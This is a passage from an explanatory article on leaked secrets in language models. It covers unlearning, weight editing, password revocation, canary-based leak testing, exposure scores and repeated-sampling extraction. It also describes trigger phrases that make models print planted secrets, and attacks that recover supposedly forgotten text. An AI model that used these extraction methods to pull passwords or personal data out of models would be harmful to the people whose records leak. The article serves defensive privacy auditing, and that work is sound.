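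Che and colleagues planted the triggers deliberately, but a company could easily create the same situation by accident. It might make a model unlearn ticket 20417 and use the rest of its records as the text to keep. If an agent's transcript in those records also contains the password, unlearning will reinforce that copy. The model would then pass a test that starts with the ticket's wording, but might still reveal the password when asked about the agent's task.

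Forgotten text can also return. Che and colleagues cite studies in which models that had passed unlearning checks could produce the text again after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data. The attack in *Sleeping Secrets* similarly brought back email addresses that had faded from the model's memory. In a feedback loop, the company keeps fine-tuning the model, so the result of a check done just after unlearning may not hold for the next version.

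The experiments by Szep and colleagues were more encouraging, since unlearning lowered the quality of follow-up plans only slightly. But for all of these methods, the evidence shows only that certain prompts no longer retrieve the information, not that it has left the weights.

### Editing out a single fact

Model editing changes selected weights directly, usually in one or a few layers. Inside the model, the text before a password produces a list of numbers, k, which a matrix of weights, W, turns into an output, Wk. If that output leads to the password, the company can choose a harmless output, v, and calculate a new matrix:

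W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k exactly to v. For any other input x, the output changes in proportion to kᵀx, which measures how much x overlaps with k. This explains both ways editing can fail. Other database commands produce inputs similar to k, so the edit changes the model's answers to them too. A very different question may produce an input that hardly overlaps with k, so it can still retrieve the password. Published methods use more elaborate calculations to avoid changing unrelated text, but they have the same problem.

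Editing severely damaged the support model in Marinelli and Eckhoff's experiment. This may be partly because all its passwords came after the same phrase, as passwords in tickets often do. Better methods may do less damage.

The table compares the options for a password that a company knows its model has memorised. The computing costs are rough estimates.

| Option | Computing cost | Effect on other answers | What may remain |
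|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | One full training run | Little, apart from the lost data | Copies the company failed to find, and old checkpoints |
| Retrain one part or adapter | A fraction of a run | Little, but every part learns from less data | The same |
| Unlearning | A short training run | Perplexity rose by 2% to 183% in the tests above | Other routes to the password, and recovery after fine-tuning |
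| Editing | Usually less than unlearning | Severe in the password experiment | Other routes to the password |
| Replace the password | Almost none | None | A password that no longer works |

### Why the company still has to revoke the key

None of the methods that change the model affects copies of the password elsewhere. It may still be in the original ticket, backups, agent transcripts, an AI provider's logs, or a checkpoint that someone downloaded. Someone may also have extracted it before the company noticed. Revoking the password immediately makes every copy useless for logging in, including those the company doesn't know about.

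Revoking the password is also much easier to check than making the model forget it. The company can try the old password and see that the database rejects it, but no set of questions can prove that a model will never produce a particular string. The company should therefore revoke the password first, even if it plans to retrain the model. It should then search the database's records for logins that nobody can explain, because revoking the password does not undo anything an intruder has already done with it.

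The replacement password has to stay out of the training data, or the next version of the model may memorise it. If `svc_invoice` used the same password on other systems, the company has to change it there too. If people choose passwords by a pattern, such as a bird, a landscape word and four digits, the old password can help an attacker guess the new one. A randomly generated replacement avoids this.

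Leaked personal data and infrastructure details cannot be revoked, so it is easier to justify the expense of retraining and the loss of accuracy from training with differential privacy in the first place.

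## How can a model be tested for leaks before people are given access?

A company can test its model with canaries before releasing it, and nobody is harmed if one leaks. Dragos's canaries tested the companies that handle prompts, not the models. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the standard version of the test:

1. Choose a format with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
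2. Fill the gap with a random value and insert the result into the training data. Insert other canaries a different number of times.
3. Train the model with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to the canary and to the other values that could fill the gap.
5. Rank the canary among these values and convert the rank into a score called exposure.

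exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(canary's rank)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the model assigns the canary the highest probability, the canary's rank is 1. Log₂ of 1 is zero, so the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 19.9 bits. A number that wasn't in the training data would typically rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

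In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a small collection of financial news. The trained model ranked it first and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. But the most probable first digit was 0, so someone who generated a number by taking the most probable digit at each step would have got the wrong one. Exposure, which is calculated from the ranking, therefore detects memorisation that an ordinary conversation would miss. The four-digit codes that OpenAI's model typically ranked about 970th had an exposure of 3.4 bits out of a possible 13.3, a weak but real trace of memorisation.

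Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computing. Testers can score a random sample instead, but if the canary scores better than all 1,000 candidates in a sample, they know only that its exposure is probably around 10 or more. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the sampled scores and used it to estimate how many of the remaining candidates would score better than the canary.

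They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The model was trained on a billion word sequences from users' emails. Canaries that appeared only once left no measurable trace, and even those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. At that exposure, a canary with three unknown words still ranked behind about a billion or more other phrases.

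The test can also help a company choose its training settings. Carlini and colleagues trained the same model with two sets of settings and got almost the same accuracy, but with one set, an attacker could extract a canary that appeared nine times in the training data. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown which settings were safer.

### Designing canaries for logs and tickets

Developers who plant canaries (test strings) in training data have often reported that their models memorise little, while researchers keep extracting text from similar models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, think weak canaries explain the difference. Attackers look for the text a model memorised best, and the random strings used as canaries are often memorised less well.

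In one test, ten models were fine-tuned on conversations to which canaries had been added, each made of ordinary text followed by a one-token secret. The testers then measured how many of these canaries they could identify as training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the canaries left out of training.

| Model | Random token | Token that rarely follows the one before it | New token, used only in canaries |
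|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8% | 25.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

A developer who tested Qwen2.5-0.5B with random canaries would have concluded that it memorised almost nothing. Canaries made of tokens that rarely follow the one before them were easier to detect than random ones on all ten models. Canaries made of new tokens were often easier still, but on Llama-3.2-1B they were harder to detect than random ones. Detection fell sharply when the loss covered the surrounding text as well as the secret, because that text adds noise to the score. A company checking whether a model has memorised a password from a ticket should therefore score only the password, not the whole ticket.

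These figures concern membership inference. Less extreme canaries work better for extraction. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but readable emails, then used them as canaries when fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next ten more often for these emails than for random tokens, form letters with invented personal details, or real emails. Canaries close to gibberish worked best for membership inference.

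A canary for a company's tickets should look like something an engineer would paste:

```
Stock reports have been empty since 02:15. I ran:

  psql "host=db-stk-02.corp.example user=svc_stock password=dunlin-Fell-2096"
```

The canary's account doesn't exist, but its password has the same pattern as the one in ticket 20417. If software builds each password from one of 200 birds, one of 50 landscape words and one of 10,000 numbers, there are 100 million possible passwords and the maximum exposure is 26.6 bits. The company can paste the same command into several otherwise different tickets, as real engineers do. Mitchell and colleagues used 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies, which would cover most tickets, but hostnames in logs would need many more. Some canaries should appear in the resolutions and others only in the tickets, because a model may memorise a password in one place and only learn to copy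 it in the other.

The canaries must also be hard to guess, because a model completing an easily guessed canary is not evidence of a leak. Che and colleagues tested a model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 4. For this model, their formula requires canaries with at least 9.1 bits of randomness. Guessing from the preceding text alone, without the trained model, reproduced 32% of the canaries below that threshold and none of the 39 above it.

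To separate memorisation from guessing, the company should generate twice as many canaries as it needs, train on a random half and keep the rest as controls. It also has to decide whether to add the training canaries before or after filtering. A canary that the filter removes can't be used to test the model, so a company that wants to test both the filter and the model needs two sets, one added before filtering and one after.

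Carlini and colleagues trained a separate test model, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training data of the model that people will use. This avoids a second training run and tests the released model itself, but it adds some clutter to the data. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of their training examples to get clear statistics, more than they would expect a company to use. Panda and colleagues needed only 1,000 canaries, about 0.003% of their data.

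Some operational data already contains usable canaries. Rossi (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, proposes using random strings with a known format, such as SSH keys (which give access to servers) and file hashes. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real one. Testers can therefore use this method on a model trained without planted canaries.

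### Why one attempt isn't enough

Many tests ask the model once for its most probable continuation. A model that prints a password once in a thousand attempts will almost always pass such a test. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, count repeated attempts instead. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

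1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance in one attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a password on each attempt, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it. A company that knows the password can calculate its chance of appearing without making those attempts. It can feed the model the prompt followed by the password once, then multiply the probabilities of the password's tokens to get the chance of the model producing it in one attempt. From that, it can calculate the chance of the password appearing over any number of attempts. The probabilities should reflect the sampling settings that users will get.

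Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 Enron emails from its training data. The most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens in 1.3% of cases, while unlimited sampling would recover 9.04%. In one example from a larger model, the most probable continuation went wrong at the 37th token, where the correct token ranked second. Random sampling would still produce the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

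A single test can also exaggerate the risk. Someone using random sampling would need about 17 attempts per email to have an even chance of recovering 1.3% of these emails. The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B looked riskier than GPT-Neo 1.3B when each gave only its most probable answer, but safer under repeated sampling.

A model might produce a passage by luck if given enough attempts, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with emails the model had never seen. Almost none of these had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. Shorter secrets need their own controls, because a model is much more likely to produce a particular four-digit number by chance than a particular 50-token passage.

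Repeating a prompt reveals less when the model has memorised the text well. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), prompts that produced training text at least once in ten attempts did so four to seven times on average. A few attempts per canary will therefore find the worst leaks, and the calculation above applies to the rest.

### What averages hide

Testers often summarise membership inference in a single score. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows that a score near 0.5, which is chance, can misleadingly suggest that a model is safe.

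On a clean benchmark, generating text from Pythia models revealed almost nothing beyond what a simple word-counting program could work out from the records alone. But Maricato also gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before an email address or phone number in each of 500 training documents, and sampled 32 continuations of each. The model reproduced the exact address or number for 83 of the documents (16.6%). This count excludes any address or number that the model also produced after unrelated text, since it might produce a common one anywhere.

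The two measurements used different documents, so they don't show that the same records passed one test and failed the other. Still, they fit the earlier finding that privacy scores poorly predict which canaries an attacker can extract. An average over thousands of records barely changes when a few dozen leak completely, so a good average doesn't mean everyone in the records is protected.

The 16.6% is an average. Maricato found leaks in 35.8% of documents where the preceding text was code, markup or configuration, compared with 12.1% in ordinary prose. A company should report results separately for logs, configuration files and tickets, because many harmless tickets could otherwise hide a serious problem with the configuration files.

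Averages can also make a model look worse than it is. On another benchmark, the word-counting program scored 0.97 without using the model, because the training documents were older than the others and described different events. A company could easily make the same mistake by comparing the January logs it trained on with June logs it didn't use, because dates and software versions would distinguish the two sets. Choosing control canaries at random avoids this problem.

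Maricato also used the test to check whether removing duplicate documents from the training data reduces leakage. A version of Pythia 2.8B trained on deduplicated documents leaked 14.0% of the values, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be chance. Deduplication may still help, since the deduplicated model made about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset and so saw some documents more than once. But a company should test the model it trained instead of assuming that a standard precaution worked.

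### Memorisation and extraction can disagree

Liu and colleagues measure extraction risk by how much work an attacker must do. According to Che and colleagues, a model meets this standard if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it output a protected sequence of tokens. If the best prompt reveals a password once in a thousand attempts, b is about 10. This measure is closer to what a company wants to know than a membership score is, but nobody can try every prompt, so a test can show only that the attacks it used needed many queries.

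Che and colleagues built models for which membership tests and extraction tests disagree. In one, they fine-tuned Pythia-410M so that a secret was one of 256 roughly equally likely continuations. A membership test identified the secret perfectly, but an attacker with 16 guesses found it in only one of 16 trials, as expected by chance. A company that relied on the membership test would treat the secret as exposed, even though an attacker would be unlikely to extract it.

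The opposite case, where a test misses a leak, is more dangerous. Che and colleagues studied it using trigger phrases like those in their unlearning experiments. Two larger models printed the secret at least 98% of the time when given the trigger, but almost never when given the beginning of the document that the secret was supposed to belong to. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of five common membership tests caught only 8–23% of secrets of one or two tokens, but 94–98% of those with 16 tokens. A method that takes more computation, because it trains additional models for comparison, caught them all.

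Some prompts might not reveal a password that the model memorised from an agent's transcript, so testers should try several for each canary, such as the start of the ticket, the same command in a different ticket, and a plain question about the database. They should also calculate exposure and investigate when it disagrees with the extraction results.

The test prompts should include any text the finished assistant will add, such as retrieved documents. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured extraction of training data from three open models with and without retrieved text in the prompt. The retrieved text prevented some leaks and caused others. If users can turn retrieval off, the company needs to test the assistant with and without it.

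### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company tests 800 independent canaries and extracts none. If the true leak rate is r, the chance that all n canaries stay hidden is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Canaries tested, none extracted | 95% upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
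| 800 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If none of the 800 canaries leak in the test, the true leak rate could still be about 0.37%. In the earlier example, a filter with 94% recall left 480 secrets in the tickets. If those secrets resemble the canaries, that rate would expose almost two of them, so an attacker could still get a real password from a model that passed the test.

The formula should use the number of independent canaries, not the number of extraction attempts. If a company plants the same 800 canaries in 12 training runs and all 9,600 attempts to extract them fail, that is weaker evidence than failing to extract 9,600 separate canaries, so a limit of 0.03%, based on 9,600 attempts, would be too low. Each repetition level also needs its own limit. If only 100 of the 800 canaries appeared 50 times, the limit for secrets with 50 copies is 3.0%.

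The limit applies only to the attack the company tried, on that version of the model. A different prompt might work, and so might the same prompt after further training. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean result necessary but often insufficient, and recommend using differential privacy as well. A clean result is most convincing when the same test finds leaks in a model trained without protection, because that shows the test can detect them.

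### Deciding who gets access

The acceptable level of risk depends on how sensitive the text is and how many questions an attacker can ask, so Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a single level. Suppose the prompt most likely to extract a password succeeds once in a million attempts. If staff send that prompt 10,000 times before the next version replaces the model, the chance that the password appears is about 1%. If users of a public service send it a million times, the chance is about 63%. Limiting how often each person can ask reduces the risk from a single attacker but doesn't cap the total number of attempts across all users.

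The same model can therefore be acceptable for one group of users but not for another. The table suggests how a company might match its tests to the model's users. These suggestions follow from the experiments and are not an established standard.

| Who would get access | What to test | When to withhold access |
|---|---|---|
| The team that owns the records | Normal use through chat | If the model reveals secrets that only some team members may see |
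| All staff | Chat, with real ticket openings and as many attempts as staff could make | If it reveals any canary from records that some staff can't open |
| Customers of a vendor | The same, plus token probabilities if customers can see them | If it reveals any canary planted in another customer's records |
| Anyone who can fine-tune or download the model | Exposure, and extraction again after further fine-tuning | If the canaries score clearly higher than the controls |

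The last row is the strictest because the company can't limit the number of attempts or take the model back. For the other groups, the company can give a small team access first and add more people later. If a canary leaks only when it appears 30 times in the training data, the company can look for real strings that appear that often, remove them and retrain. If a canary that appears only once leaks, removing repeated strings won't be enough, and the company should limit access to people who are allowed to read the underlying records.

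Frequent releases leave little time for testing. A company that updates its model every five hours can't run a long attack on each version, but it can use 800 short queries to calculate the probability the model assigns to each of 800 canaries. It could do that for every checkpoint, run the slower attacks once a week, and let customers use only versions that have passed both tests.
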